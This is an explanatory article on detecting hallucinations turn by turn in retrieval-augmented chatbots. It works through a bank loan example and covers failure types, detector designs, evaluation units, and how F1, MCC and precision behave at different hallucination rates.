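# Turn-level detection of hallucinations in retrieval-augmented generation: task design, metrics and what binary scores conceal

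## Chatbots that answer from documents, and how their replies go wrong

A chatbot built with retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) fetches passages for each question. Its language model, a program that writes text a word or part of a word at a time, then answers from those passages rather than from its training alone. Companies use RAG where their own rules change often. Wang, Tu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Self-evolving Agentic Customer Support System at LinkedIn* that LinkedIn's customer-support chatbot answers from retrieved help articles because support knowledge changes too quickly for retraining.

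Even when a model is given the right passages, it can write things they don't support. RAGTruth is a public collection of nearly 18,000 replies that people marked up word by word. *Grounding Probes* (Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski, 2026) reports that GPT-4 wrote unsupported content in 9.3% of its replies in this collection, and some weaker models did so in more than half. Hallucination detection is the automatic search for such replies. A turn is one user message and the chatbot's reply to it, and turn-level detection checks each reply as the chatbot produces it, using the conversation so far.

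### From the customer's message to the reply

Suppose a bank's chatbot answers questions about personal loans. A customer asks how much she can borrow, and the chatbot replies that personal loans go up to 20,000 euros. Her second message is "And what does it cost to pay it off early?"

A search engine can do little with that message, because the loan appears only as "it". Many systems therefore have a language model first rewrite the message using the earlier turns, called the dialogue history. Here the rewritten query might be "What fee does the bank charge for repaying a personal loan early?" *MTRAG* (Katsis, Rosenthal and colleagues, 2025) gives a shorter example, in which "its address?" follows an exchange about who runs Apple and becomes a question about the address of Apple Inc. The rewrite is an interpretation of the message, and a wrong one makes the system search for the wrong passages.

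Next, a retriever compares the query with short passages cut beforehand from the bank's documents and returns the closest matches. Suppose it finds this extract from the loan terms: "A borrower who repays a personal loan in full within three years of signing pays a fee of 1% of the outstanding balance. After three years there is no fee. Borrowers may request early repayment in the app or at a branch."

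Retrieval gets harder as a conversation goes on. Katsis and colleagues had annotators hold 110 conversations with a live RAG system, correcting its passages and replies as they went. The best of three retrievers, working from rewritten queries, put 89% of the relevant passages in its top five for opening questions and 47% for later ones. Rewriting the queries helped all three retrievers. Using the whole conversation as the query worked worse than using the last message alone, often because the retrievers kept returning the same passages.

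Finally, the language model receives the history, the new message and the passages, and writes its reply. A good reply would be "1% of what you still owe if you repay within three years of signing, and nothing after that."

### Faithful is not the same as true

A hallucination here is a reply that departs from its context, meaning the retrieved passages and the dialogue history. A reply that keeps to its context is faithful. Faithfulness is separate from factuality, which is whether the reply is true of the world, and a reply can have either one without the other.

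Suppose the chatbot gives the correct fee and adds that paying early also reduces the total interest. That is true of ordinary loans, but nothing in the extract supports it, so the reply is unfaithful even though it is true. Now suppose the bank raised the fee to 1.5% last month, but the old page is still in the index. The chatbot replies "1%", which matches the page. The reply is false, but a detector that compares it with the page should not flag it, because it is faithful to that page.

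Outdated pages are a serious source of error. Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026), in *Stale-Document Poisoning*, collected 317 cases from medicine, law, software and platform policy in which an official position had reversed. They took the questions a model answered correctly without any document, then gave it a genuine but superseded document. This overturned 30% of the correct answers from a Llama model and 37% from a Qwen model, both open-weight. When the prompt told the models to follow the document, the rates rose to 66% and 75%. A bank that wants fewer unsupported replies will probably give its chatbot a similar instruction, which makes the chatbot more dependent on a current index. Adding dates to the prompt helped only modestly, but the larger Qwen model switched to the current answer in all 50 test cases once the prompt stated when the old guidance had stopped applying.

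Not everyone accepts a definition that counts true statements as hallucinations. Fadeeva, Rubashevskii and colleagues (2025), in *Faithfulness-Aware Uncertainty Quantification for Fact-Checking the Output of Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, argue that only factual errors deserve the name. They split the probability that a claim is true into two routes:

P(true) = P(faithful) × P(true, given faithful) + P(unfaithful) × P(true, given unfaithful)

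In an invented example, a claim has a 90% chance of being faithful to the retrieved documents, which are right 80% of the time. If the model made the claim up, it has a 30% chance of being true. The claim's overall chance of being true is then 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.75. Even if the claim were certain to be faithful, this would rise only to 0.8. *HalluDetect* (2025), which deals with legal chatbots, raises a related concern that checking claims against the retrieved documents alone can flag legitimate general knowledge as hallucination.

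Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RT4CHART*, favour the strict definition. Their example is a user who asks whether a subscription plan includes priority email support. The provider's documents are the authority on that, the details vary between plans and over time, and an auditor can check every claim by reading the documents. The choice of definition depends largely on whether anyone can establish the truth without the documents. People can do this for general facts about loan interest but mostly not for one bank's repayment fee, which favours the strict definition in customer service.

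Labeling whether claims are true also takes a lot of work. Fadeeva and colleagues had a model with web search judge claims. Its "true" verdicts were right about 90% of the time, but its "false" or "unverifiable" verdicts were right only about 40% of the time, so people had to recheck those by hand.

The strictness of a grounding check can be a product setting. AWS's *Use contextual grounding check to filter hallucinations in responses* describes a check that Amazon's cloud service sells in two tiers. The stricter tier lowers a reply's score even for reasonable inferences and conversational phrasing, and the same reply can score differently in the other tier.

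Other papers use different terms. Alansari and Luqman (2025), in *Large Language Models Hallucination*, call an error intrinsic if it contradicts the source and extrinsic if it adds something the source does not contain. Cho, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *K-FinHallu*, a test set of Korean financial dialogues, say they study only intrinsic hallucination, yet they include unsupported additions. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) takes such overlapping schemes as a sign that researchers are still settling on categories.

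### Answerability and the kinds of failure

A question is answerable if the context holds enough evidence to answer it. Cho and colleagues classify failures by whether the question is answerable. Four kinds are possible when it is, and one when it is not. The table applies their scheme to the customer's question about early repayment.

| Kind of reply | Passages retrieved | Reply | Why it gets this label |
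|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful answer | Personal-loan terms | "1% of the outstanding balance within three years of signing, then nothing." | It matches the terms. |
| Contradictory | Personal-loan terms | "1% of the original loan amount within three years of signing, then nothing." | The terms apply the 1% to the outstanding balance. |
| Unverifiable | Personal-loan terms | "1% of the outstanding balance within three years, though branches can waive it for long-standing customers." | The terms mention no waiver. |
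| Irrelevant | Personal-loan terms | "You can request early repayment in the app or at a branch." | It is correct, but she asked about the cost. |
| False refusal | Personal-loan terms | "I could not find a fee for early repayment." | The fee is in the terms. |
| False acceptance | Mortgage and credit-card pages only | "1% of the outstanding balance within three years of signing, then nothing." | Nothing retrieved supports a figure for personal loans. |
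| True refusal | Mortgage and credit-card pages only | "I could not find a fee for early repayment." | It is correct: the evidence is missing. |

The two refusals use the same words. Whether the chatbot was right to decline depends entirely on the passages, so a detector that treats all refusals as safe, or all as faults, will get one of the two wrong. The faithful answer and the false acceptance are also identical. In the false acceptance, the model may have learned the fee in training or guessed it. The fee happens to be right, but neither the customer nor the bank can tell.

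A very small change in wording can create a contradiction. Cho and colleagues list a swapped financial term, a changed number, and a lost or altered qualifier such as "only" or "within". A reply can also contradict earlier turns in the conversation. If the chatbot's second reply gave the loan ceiling as 15,000 euros, it would contradict the first, and someone who read only the second would not notice.

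A check that looks only for support in the source will miss irrelevant replies. AWS gives the example of a source that names the capitals of the UK and Japan. Asked for the capital of Japan, a model replies that London is the capital of the UK. The reply is fully supported by the source but does not answer the question, so AWS scores relevance separately from grounding.

The scheme leaves out questions that the passages only partly answer. If the customer had asked for the fee and how many days the repayment takes to process, the loan terms would have covered half of her question, and the best reply would answer that half and decline to answer the rest. Katsis and colleagues label partially answerable questions separately.

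With only two labels, faithful answers and true refusals go into one group and all five failures into the other, even though the failures have quite different consequences for the bank. Quoting a wrong fee may lead to a complaint or a loss, while a false refusal probably leads to a phone call to a branch.

### Four families of detector

A detector is a model or program that labels a reply as faithful or hallucinated, usually by computing a score and comparing it with a cut-off. Four designs were common in 2025 and 2026.

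The operator can prompt a general-purpose language model to check the reply, giving it the conversation, the passages, the reply and a set of instructions. The prompt that Cho and colleagues used lists the five failures, tells the model not to rely on its own knowledge and asks for a single digit, 0 or 1. This method needs no training data, but *Toward Faithful Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Sparse Autoencoders* (Xiong, He and colleagues, 2025) points to the high cost of running an external judge.

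MiniCheck is one of the best-known small classifiers trained to check whether a source supports a response. It takes both texts and returns a single score. The version that Rathmayr and colleagues tested has 770 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), far fewer than a general-purpose chatbot.

LettuceDetect is smaller still, at 150 or 396 million parameters. It marks each token (a word or part of a word) as supported or unsupported, so a reviewer can see which words to check. Its developers trained it on the human markings in RAGTruth, and it took 53 to 81 milliseconds per reply in the same tests. Token-level taggers like this can miss a fluent paraphrase of content that isn't in the source.

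A probe is a simple classifier trained on a language model's hidden states, the lists of numbers that each of its layers produces as it reads text. Most earlier probes needed the hidden states of the model that wrote the reply, so they could not check chatbots that run on a closed commercial service. Rathmayr and colleagues instead feed the passages, question and reply to a separate "observer" model, average its middle-layer states over the words of the reply, and apply a linear classifier fitted on 15,090 labelled replies. With their smallest observer, the check took 60 milliseconds.

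Some systems also use the chatbot's uncertainty as a warning sign. Alansari and Luqman note that this method often fails when a model is confident and wrong.

The evidence on which family works best is mixed. With each of their four observer models, Rathmayr and colleagues separated faithful from hallucinated replies better by reading the hidden states than by asking the same model for a verdict, but those models were fairly small. Parchiev, Filimonov and colleagues (2026), in *SIRIN*, a toolkit that runs several kinds of detector side by side, found that a prompted commercial model, GPT-5.4-mini, was about level with the best probes on RAGTruth. A small Qwen model that they trained further on labelled replies beat both. *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (2026) also found that prompted judges often rival detectors trained on labels, unlike in earlier work, and suggests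 that better models and a carefully written prompt may explain the change. The strength of the underlying model and the supply of labelled data seem to matter at least as much as the family. RAGTruth consists of single replies, so a ranking on it may not hold for later turns of a conversation.

### What an operator does with the result

The most direct use of a detector is to block replies. In the AWS service, the operator sets a minimum score, for example 0.7, and the service replaces any reply that scores lower with a standard message. The operator can also choose to record the detection and let the reply through. Blocking can cause false refusals, because when the detector wrongly flags a faithful reply, the customer gets no answer to an answerable question.

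Parchiev and colleagues measured that trade-off in a chatbot with long-term memory. One check tested whether the question could be answered from the retrieved material before the model wrote anything, and another examined the finished reply. With GPT-5.4-mini doing both checks, the accuracy of the answers users received rose from 62.4% to 79.3%, but the system withheld an answer to 35.9% of questions.

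A person can also review a flagged reply. *Zero Hallucination, by Construction* (2026) describes a claims-processing system that holds back poorly grounded output for human review. In *Benchmarking and Learning Real-World Customer Service Dialogue* (2025), people check flagged replies to improve the detector, and its false alarms become difficult training examples.

The third use is to track the rate of flagged replies over time, so that a rise after a change to the documents or the prompt shows up early. Wang and colleagues use groundedness checks when deciding whether to release a new version of LinkedIn's chatbot or return to the previous one. On 100 support chats, their automatic evaluation agreed with human labels 87% of the time when it scored groundedness, relevance and completeness separately, and 67% when it gave a single overall score.

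## What the detector is asked to judge: a claim, an answer, a turn or a conversation

Cho and colleagues define the turn-level task formally for K-FinHallu. At turn n, the detector receives four things:

- Hₙ, the dialogue history: every earlier message and reply in order, from (q₁, a₁) to (qₙ₋₁, aₙ₋₁)
- qₙ, the user's current message
- Pₙ, the passages retrieved for this turn
- aₙ, the chatbot's reply

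The chatbot writes its reply aₙ from the conversation history Hₙ, the user's question qₙ and the retrieved passages Pₙ, so aₙ = f(Hₙ, qₙ, Pₙ). The reply should draw only on Hₙ and Pₙ, and the detector predicts whether it is faithful or hallucinated.

In the bank's chat, q₂ is the customer's question about paying the loan off early. H₂ contains her first question and the reply giving a ceiling of 20,000 euros, P₂ contains the extract from the loan terms, and a₂ is the reply about the 1% fee. The label applies only to a₂. If the ceiling in the first reply was wrong, that was a hallucination at turn 1, and a₂ can still be faithful. The detector also receives nothing after a₂, so it cannot use a later complaint from the customer that a branch quoted her a different fee.

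### Smaller and larger units

Other tests ask for a verdict on part of a reply, on an answer without any history, or on a whole conversation.

| Unit | What the detector reads | What it labels | When the verdict can come | Main use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claim or span | The reply and its sources | Each claim, sentence or word | Once the reply is written | Showing a reviewer what to check |
| Single answer | Question, passages, answer | The answer | Before the user sees it | Checking a tool that takes one question at a time |
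| Turn | History, message, passages, reply | The latest reply | Before the user sees it | Blocking or flagging replies in a live chat |
| Conversation | All the turns, sometimes without passages | The conversation as a whole | After the conversation ends | Auditing records, comparing chatbots |

*HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) scores individual claims. Each conversation opens with one of 950 questions on law, medicine, research papers or programming, and a second model plays the user and asks two follow-up questions. The models under test must cite sources for their factual claims. A judge model then searches the web, reads the cited source in full where it can, and marks a claim as hallucinated if the source does not exist or does not support it. Reading the source catches many errors that checking the reference alone would miss. On research papers, GPT-5.2 with web search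 gave a faulty reference for 6% of its claims, but the source failed to support 52% of them.

*DiaHalu* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2024) uses the largest unit, the whole conversation. It collected 1,103 conversations between pairs of OpenAI models, and people corrected the "user" side where it sounded unnatural. Annotators gave each conversation one label and, for the hallucinated ones, also recorded the type of error, its location and an explanation.

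Papers use the term "dialogue-level" inconsistently. *HalluDial* (Luo, Shen and colleagues, 2024) also applies it to its test, but the detector judges only the current reply, given the history and some background knowledge. By Cho and colleagues' definition, that is a turn-level task. The difference matters when comparing hallucination rates. In *HalluDial*, 24% of the replies that models wrote without being told to hallucinate were hallucinated. The figure in *DiaHalu* is 43%, but it counts conversations, which average about seven rounds.

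A more recent detector, described in *Temporal Graph Network* (Rathore, Aneesh and Singh, 2026), works on DiaHalu's conversation labels. It converts each message into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It links messages that follow one another or mention the same person or thing, then updates each message's numbers using those of the messages linked to it. Finally, it merges the numbers into one summary of the conversation, which a classifier labels as factual or as one of five kinds of error. Links between messages that mention the same person or thing run in both directions, so a later message can change the numbers for an earlier one.

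The standard version correctly classified 61% of conversations as hallucinated or faithful. This is a weak result, because labeling every conversation faithful would be correct for 57% of them.

The system also gives each message a weight in the summary, which gives some indication of where the error is. In one conversation, the highest weight fell on a false statement about a Roman general. In another, it fell on the user's opening question about psychic phenomena, and the chatbot's false answer received very little weight. An operator would therefore still have to read the conversation to find the reply that needs correcting.

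### What the history changes

The detector, like the retriever, needs the earlier turns to tell what "it" refers to. Cho and colleagues rewrite complete questions with pronouns and missing words. They retrieve passages using the complete question, so the vague wording doesn't affect the search, but they give the detector the vague version. If the bank's search had returned pages on both mortgages and personal loans, a detector without the history would have no basis for flagging a reply that quoted the mortgage fee.

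Sometimes the conversation history doesn't make the meaning clear either. A customer who has asked about a personal loan and a car loan and then writes "What does it cost to pay it off early?" should probably get a question back. *RaguTeam at SemEval-2026 Task 8* (Bondarenko, Derunets et al., 2026) describes the winning entry in a competition where systems answered the last message of a conversation from supplied passages. Of the 507 test cases, 78 ended in an underspecified question. The team collected replies from seven models and had GPT-4o-mini choose the most faithful one. On the underspecified questions, this method scored slightly below the best single model (0.367 against 0.381). The team suspects that the judge sometimes chose a confident answer over a request for clarification. The gap is small, but the explanation is plausible because scoring only faithfulness gives no credit for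 asking for clarification.

To test whether detectors keep track of earlier replies, Cho and colleagues insert questions, from the fourth turn on, that ask the chatbot to confirm something it said before. Contradictions between replies seem fairly rare in real chats. *Detecting Hallucinations in Authentic LLM-Human Interactions* (Ren, Gruhlke and Lauscher, 2025) presents AuthenHallu, a collection of 800 replies from real conversations, labelled by people. Annotators classed only 9 of the 251 hallucinated replies as conflicting with the context, a class that includes replies that contradict themselves. But each conversation had just two replies, so there was little earlier text to contradict.

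A contradiction between two replies also does not show which one is wrong. Suppose the chatbot gave the loan ceiling as 20,000 euros and now writes, "I was wrong, the limit is 15,000." If the passages give 15,000, the new reply is correct. Cho and colleagues' two-label prompt counts any reply that directly contradicts the history as a hallucination, with no exception for corrections. But this reply also fits the prompt's description of a faithful answer, so the instructions do not determine which label it should get.

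*Just Ask Jev* (Guo, Deng et al., 2026) describes a detector making this mistake. Jev is a model from the company TypeSafe AI that answers questions about a text with probabilities instead of prose. One test used a multi-turn version of RAGTruth with a false detail planted in the conversation. In some cases the chatbot first went along with the detail, a report from a "Halverson Institute", and then withdrew it in its final reply, writing "I made a mistake earlier" and explaining that the text did not mention the report. The correct label for these replies is faithful, but Jev gave them a hallucination probability of 0.61 to 0.78, so a cut-off of 0.5 would flag them.

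Guo and colleagues blame the wording of their question, which asked about the turns in a way that encouraged Jev to count the earlier acceptance. Jev's answer is wrong for the last reply, though it would be reasonable for the conversation as a whole. In a live chat, an operator that blocked the reply because of this mistake would withhold the correction and leave the user with the false detail.

Chatbots also repeat their mistakes. Fan and colleagues found that 3% to 20% of the incorrect references in a model's first reply appeared again later in the conversation. In subjects that require citations, hallucination rates rose as the conversation went on, and they argue that the models were building on their own earlier errors. Repetition is probably only part of the reason, because at least 80% of the incorrect references did not return. The questions also matter, since in programming the rate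 fell from turn to turn as users moved from broad requests ("build X") to narrow ones ("fix this function").

The models in that test answered from memory or web search, so errors may carry over at a different rate in a chatbot that receives new passages at every turn. K-FinHallu cannot be used to measure that rate, because each of its hallucinated conversations contains exactly one planted error. Carry-over matters for detection because an earlier reply seems to support the repeated error.

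**Facts from the user.** Suppose the customer mentions that she signed her loan in May 2024, and the chatbot replies that she will pay the 1% fee until May 2027. The reply combines her date with the bank's rule, so it is faithful under the formal definition, which counts both Hₙ and Pₙ as context. But Cho and colleagues also class a reply as unverifiable if it includes information that the documents do not support, and their prompt repeats this. A detector that followed the prompt literally would flag this correct answer because the loan terms do not contain her signing date.

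What users say can also be false. DiaHalu labels replies that trust a faulty premise as overreliance. In one example, the user asks about a fictional Harvard professor called Chen Li, and the chatbot describes his contributions to biomaterials. Rathore and colleagues' detector gave high weights to the messages that introduced the professor but still labelled the conversation factual. A bank might sensibly accept what customers say about themselves but require a supporting document for any claim about its products.

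Many turns in a real chat contain no claim, as when a customer writes "Thanks, that helps" and the chatbot answers "You're welcome." Cho and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that every question needs retrieved documents, while DiaHalu includes small talk in 263 of its conversations. Under the two-label prompt for K-FinHallu, a reply counts as not hallucinated only if it is a correct answer based on the documents or a justified refusal. Neither "You're welcome" nor "Which loan do you mean?" qualifies. An operator who used the prompt in a live service would need to exempt such replies from checking or add a label for them. But counting them all as faithful would add easy cases to the test and lower the prevalence of hallucinations.

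### Choices in setting up a test

Cho and colleagues choose the passages themselves instead of running a live search. This lets them replace the passage that holds the answer with a similar one that lacks it, and attribute any wrong verdict to the detector rather than the retriever. But the test leaves out the errors a real search engine would make.

Fixed passages can also reveal which questions are unanswerable. In the SemEval competition, all 97 unanswerable questions came with no passages. Bondarenko and colleagues had their system return "I don't have an answer" whenever the passages were missing, which earned a perfect score on those questions. They note that a real search normally returns something, even if it is irrelevant, and recommend adding irrelevant passages to future tests. K-FinHallu already includes them with its unanswerable questions.

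**Refreshed or accumulated passages.** K-FinHallu supplies ten new passages at each turn and drops the old ones to keep out irrelevant text. Keeping them all could mean 80 passages by the eighth turn. But an answer sometimes needs an old passage. Suppose the customer asks at turn 3 what the fee would be on the largest possible loan. The correct reply, 200 euros, depends on the 20,000-euro ceiling, which came from a passage at turn 1. If the new search does not return that passage, the only remaining source for the ceiling is the chatbot's own first reply.

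**Earlier turns as evidence.** Whether "200 euros" counts as faithful then depends on whether earlier replies can support later ones. Allowing this lets one early error justify a series of later ones, but ruling it out makes the detector flag correct arithmetic. Carrying forward only the passages that earlier replies relied on would avoid both problems, though the detector would have more to read. Extra context can also make detection worse. Five of the six models that Ren and colleagues tested as detectors did slightly worse overall when they also saw the earlier turn.

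Cho and colleagues run their test with two labels, with four that separate the two kinds of refusal, and with six that name the type of failure. Even with six, the detector outputs a single digit, so a reply that misstates the fee and also invents a waiver can get only one label.

Merging several labels into two hides some mistakes. Rathore and colleagues' standard detector chose the right label out of six 55% of the time, but its score rose to 61% when only the presence of a hallucination counted. In the conversation about psychic phenomena, for example, the detector chose overreliance where the annotators had chosen non-factual, which a two-label score counts as correct.

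A check that runs before the user sees the reply can prevent harm, but it has to be fast. A call to Jev typically took 0.3 seconds in Guo and colleagues' tests. Fan and colleagues' judge may run five rounds of web search for a single claim, which suits a benchmark better than a live chat. Bondarenko and colleagues consider their combination of seven models and a judge too slow for real-time use.

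An early check also prevents later replies from building on a hallucinated one, if the operator blocks that reply and removes it from the history. A test on recorded conversations cannot measure this benefit because the history is already fixed.

### Converting labels from one unit to another

Detectors often judge small pieces of text, while operators want a decision about the whole reply. The usual solution is to flag the reply if any piece is flagged.

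*InterpDetect* (Tan, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses this rule. Its classifiers were trained on sentences from answers to questions about company financial reports. They use as input the internal signals of a small Qwen model, which indicate how far a sentence draws on the document and how far on the model's own memory. On sentences, the best classifier caught 74% of the hallucinations, and 79% of its flags were correct. On whole answers, it caught 90%, but only 64% of its flags were correct.

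The two results come from different data, and Tan and colleagues suspect that errors in their training labels made the classifier too ready to flag. But the rule itself pushes the numbers in the same direction. Hallucinated sentences made up 3,393 of the 7,799 in their data, and the answers averaged about four sentences. If the sentences used for validation had the same mix, the classifier wrongly flagged about 15% of the faithful ones. Suppose its mistakes are independent of one another. The chance that it flags a completely faithful answer of four sentences is then:

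1 − 0.85⁴ ≈ 0.48

Now take an answer with one hallucinated sentence and three faithful ones. The classifier catches the hallucinated sentence 74% of the time, but the chance that it flags at least one of the four is higher:

1 − 0.26 × 0.85³ ≈ 0.84

In the extra 10% of cases, the answer gets the right label only because the detector wrongly flags a faithful sentence. A yes-or-no score for the answer counts this as a success, but a reviewer who checked the flagged sentence would find nothing wrong with it. Requiring two flagged sentences would reduce false alarms but would miss many answers whose only fault is one wrong number.

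Another option is to report the share of claims that are hallucinated. If ten replies contain five claims each, and five of the replies have one false claim, the claim rate is 5 out of 50, or 10%, and the reply rate is 5 out of 10, or 50%. Fan and colleagues use claim rates for law, medicine and research. For programming they judge the whole reply, because a function may be defined elsewhere in the same reply, and a web search would wrongly suggest that it doesn't exist. Their overall figure averages the four subjects, so the 30% they report for Claude Opus 4.5 with web search combines three claim rates with one reply rate. It is not the chance that a user receives a flawed reply.

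The same effect appears between replies and conversations. In AuthenHallu, 251 of 800 replies (31.4%) contain a hallucination, but 163 of 400 conversations (40.8%) contain at least one. Each conversation has two replies, so 88 conversations have hallucinations in both replies and 75 have them in only one. AuthenHallu uses a wider definition of hallucination than the one here, which includes factual errors, and its chats had no retrieved passages, but neither difference affects the arithmetic.

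If errors were spread randomly across replies, about 53% of the conversations would contain at least one. The actual figure is lower because errors cluster in certain conversations. Difficult topics are one likely reason, since the error rate reached 60% for mathematics and for questions about dates. Errors carrying over from the first reply to the second would have the same effect, and these counts are not enough to separate the two explanations. Clustering makes a large difference in longer conversations, because independent errors at the same rate would affect 95% of eight-reply conversations.

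A label on a whole conversation cannot be converted into labels on its individual replies. In the 75 conversations with a single hallucinated reply, an operator who had only the conversation label would not know which of the two replies to correct.

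## The metrics and their arithmetic

Once a test specifies what the detector judges and which label is correct, the detector's scores are calculated from four counts. A hit (true positive) is a hallucinated reply that the detector flags, and a miss (false negative) is one that it lets through. A false alarm (false positive) is a faithful reply that it flags, and a correct pass (true negative) is a faithful reply that it lets through. Machine-learning papers call a table of the four counts a confusion matrix.

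Cho and colleagues tested 12 language models on K-FinHallu's 404 hallucinated and 404 faithful replies. They published four scores for each model's yes-or-no verdicts, from which the counts can be calculated. GPT-5 had a recall of 0.775, so it caught about 0.775 × 404 = 313 hallucinated replies and missed 91. Its precision, the share of flagged replies that were hallucinated, was 0.877, so it flagged about 313 / 0.877 = 357 replies. Of these, 44 were faithful, and it passed the other 360 faithful replies.

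### What each score measures

| Score | Formula | GPT-5 on K-FinHallu |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | (hits + correct passes) / all replies | 673 / 808 = 0.833 |
| Precision | hits / (hits + false alarms) | 313 / 357 = 0.877 |
| Recall | hits / (hits + misses) | 313 / 404 = 0.775 |
| False-alarm rate | false alarms / (false alarms + correct passes) | 44 / 404 = 0.109 |
| F1 | 2 × hits / (2 × hits + false alarms + misses) | 626 / 761 = 0.823 |
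| Balanced accuracy | (recall + 1 − false-alarm rate) / 2 | (0.775 + 0.891) / 2 = 0.833 |

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), and it stays close to the lower of the two. A detector with a precision of 1.0 and a recall of 0.1 has an F1 of 0.18, whereas the ordinary average is 0.55. The formula does not include correct passes, so if the test had included 10,000 more faithful replies and GPT-5 had passed them all, its accuracy would have risen to 0.99 but its F1 would have stayed at 0.823.

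Per-class accuracy is the share of a class's items that the detector labels correctly. With two labels, per-class accuracy is recall for the hallucinated class and one minus the false-alarm rate for the faithful class. Balanced accuracy is the mean of these two accuracies. Balanced accuracy equals plain accuracy on K-FinHallu only because the classes are the same size.

Precision and the false-alarm rate both depend on the number of false alarms, but they have different denominators. On this test, 12% of GPT-5's flags were wrong (44 of 357), and it flagged 11% of the faithful replies (44 of 404). The two figures are close because half of the replies are hallucinated, but they can differ widely in a live service.

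### One F1 score can describe very different detectors

The same calculation gives approximate counts for the other models.

| Detector | Hits | Misses | False alarms | Accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 313 | 91 | 44 | 0.833 | 0.823 |
| GPT-4o | 315 | 89 | 141 | 0.715 | 0.733 |
| Qwen3-32B | 248 | 156 | 26 | 0.775 | 0.732 |
| EXAONE-4.0-32B | 306 | 98 | 131 | 0.717 | 0.728 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 387 | 17 | 357 | 0.537 | 0.674 |
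| Flag every reply | 404 | 0 | 404 | 0.500 | 0.667 |
| Qwen3-8B | 215 | 189 | 38 | 0.720 | 0.655 |

GPT-4o, Qwen3-32B and LG's EXAONE-4.0-32B have F1 scores within 0.005 of one another, even though GPT-4o flags many more replies as hallucinated than Qwen3-32B does. A bank that used GPT-4o to block replies would wrongly block about one faithful reply in three, compared with about one in sixteen for Qwen3-32B. But Qwen3-32B misses 156 of the 404 hallucinations, while GPT-4o misses 89.

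The table also includes a rule that flags every reply. Its recall is 1 and its precision equals the prevalence π, so its F1 is 2π / (1 + π), or 0.667 when half the replies are hallucinated. This is higher than Qwen3-8B's F1, although Qwen3-8B classifies 72% of replies correctly and the rule only 50%. Llama-3.1-8B also scored above Qwen3-8B, and it came close to following the rule, flagging about 744 of the 808 replies. An F1 score therefore means little without this baseline, and Guo and colleagues report it for every benchmark on which they test Jev. The baseline falls quickly as hallucinations become rarer, to 0.36 at a prevalence of 21.9% and 0.10 at 5%.

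The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) uses all four counts:

MCC = (hits × correct passes − false alarms × misses) / √(flagged × passed × hallucinated × faithful)

Here "flagged" and "passed" are the numbers of replies the detector put in each group, and "hallucinated" and "faithful" are the true totals. The result is 1 for perfect detection, about 0 for guessing and −1 when every verdict is wrong. *The advantages of the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) over F1 score* (Chicco and Jurman, 2020) recommends MCC because a detector can score high only by doing well on all four counts.

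On K-FinHallu, MCC separates detectors that F1 does not. Qwen3-32B scores 0.58, while GPT-4o and EXAONE both score 0.43. Qwen3-8B scores 0.47 and Llama-3.1-8B scores 0.14, the reverse of their order on F1. For the rule that flags everything, the MCC formula gives 0/0, which people usually count as 0.

*TRIAGE*, a guide to reporting results for clinical AI, notes that no single score has yet become a universal standard. The MCC has limits for this task because it weights misses and false alarms by a fixed formula, however serious each is for the operator, and because it changes with prevalence. Publishing recall and the false-alarm rate together is probably more useful than any single score, because a reader can calculate the other scores from those two and the prevalence.

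### Precision falls when hallucinations are rare

Half of the replies in K-FinHallu are hallucinated, which is far more than most operators would accept in a live chatbot. To see what happens at other rates, take N replies with prevalence π, and a detector with recall r and false-alarm rate f. There are πN hallucinated replies, and the detector flags πrN of them. There are (1 − π)N faithful replies, and it flags (1 − π)fN of those. Precision is the first number of flags divided by the sum of both, and N cancels:

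precision = πr / (πr + (1 − π)f)

The next table applies GPT-5's rates (r = 0.775, f = 0.109) to 1,000 replies. The 21.9% rate is Cho and colleagues' estimate for one deployed financial chatbot, and the last two rates in the table are hypothetical.

| Prevalence | Hits | False alarms | Precision | F1 | Accuracy | Accuracy if nothing is flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 387 | 54 | 0.877 | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.50 |
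| 21.9% | 170 | 85 | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.87 | 0.78 |
| 5% | 39 | 103 | 0.27 | 0.40 | 0.89 | 0.95 |
| 1% | 8 | 108 | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.89 | 0.99 |

The detector is equally good in every row. At 5% prevalence, nearly three flags in four are wrong, because faithful replies outnumber hallucinated ones by 19 to 1 and a false-alarm rate of 10.9% therefore produces more false flags than correct ones. For half of the flags to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to 4.1%.

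GPT-5's accuracy, by contrast, rises as hallucinations become rarer, but when 5% of turns contain hallucinations, a detector that never flags anything would score higher than GPT-5, at 0.95. GPT-5's balanced accuracy stays at 0.833 at every hallucination rate, compared with 0.5 for the detector that never flags anything.

A detector with low precision can still be useful. At 5% prevalence, GPT-5 would pass about 858 of the 1,000 replies, and about 11 of those would be hallucinated. If the operator blocked the rest, the hallucinated share of replies reaching customers would fall from 5% to 1.3%. Whether that reduction justifies wrongly blocking 103 replies depends on how much harm each kind of error does.

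**Changes in ranking.** The formula is easier to use with odds. The odds that a flag is correct equal the odds that any reply is hallucinated, multiplied by r/f:

precision / (1 − precision) = π / (1 − π) × r / f

The ratio of recall to false-alarm rate, r/f, is 7.1 for GPT-5, 9.5 for Qwen3-32B and 2.2 for GPT-4o. As hallucinations get rarer, F1 depends more on this ratio and less on recall, so the ranking of detectors can change. On K-FinHallu, GPT-5 has an F1 of 0.823 and Qwen3-32B has 0.732. At a prevalence of 5%, the same recall and false-alarm rates would give Qwen3-32B the higher F1, 0.43 against 0.40.

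The two best models on the test change places even sooner. Gemini-2.5-Flash leads Gemini-2.5-Pro in F1 by 0.860 to 0.849 on the balanced set, but at 21.9% prevalence Pro leads by 0.77 to 0.75. An F1 ranking from a balanced test therefore applies to services in which half the replies are hallucinated.

The formula assumes that r and f stay fixed while π changes, which may not hold in a real service. Recall is an average over the kinds of error in the test, so it shifts if a live chatbot makes those errors in different proportions. The false-alarm rate also depends on how the faithful replies are written. A chatbot that paraphrases freely may set off more false alarms than one that quotes its documents.

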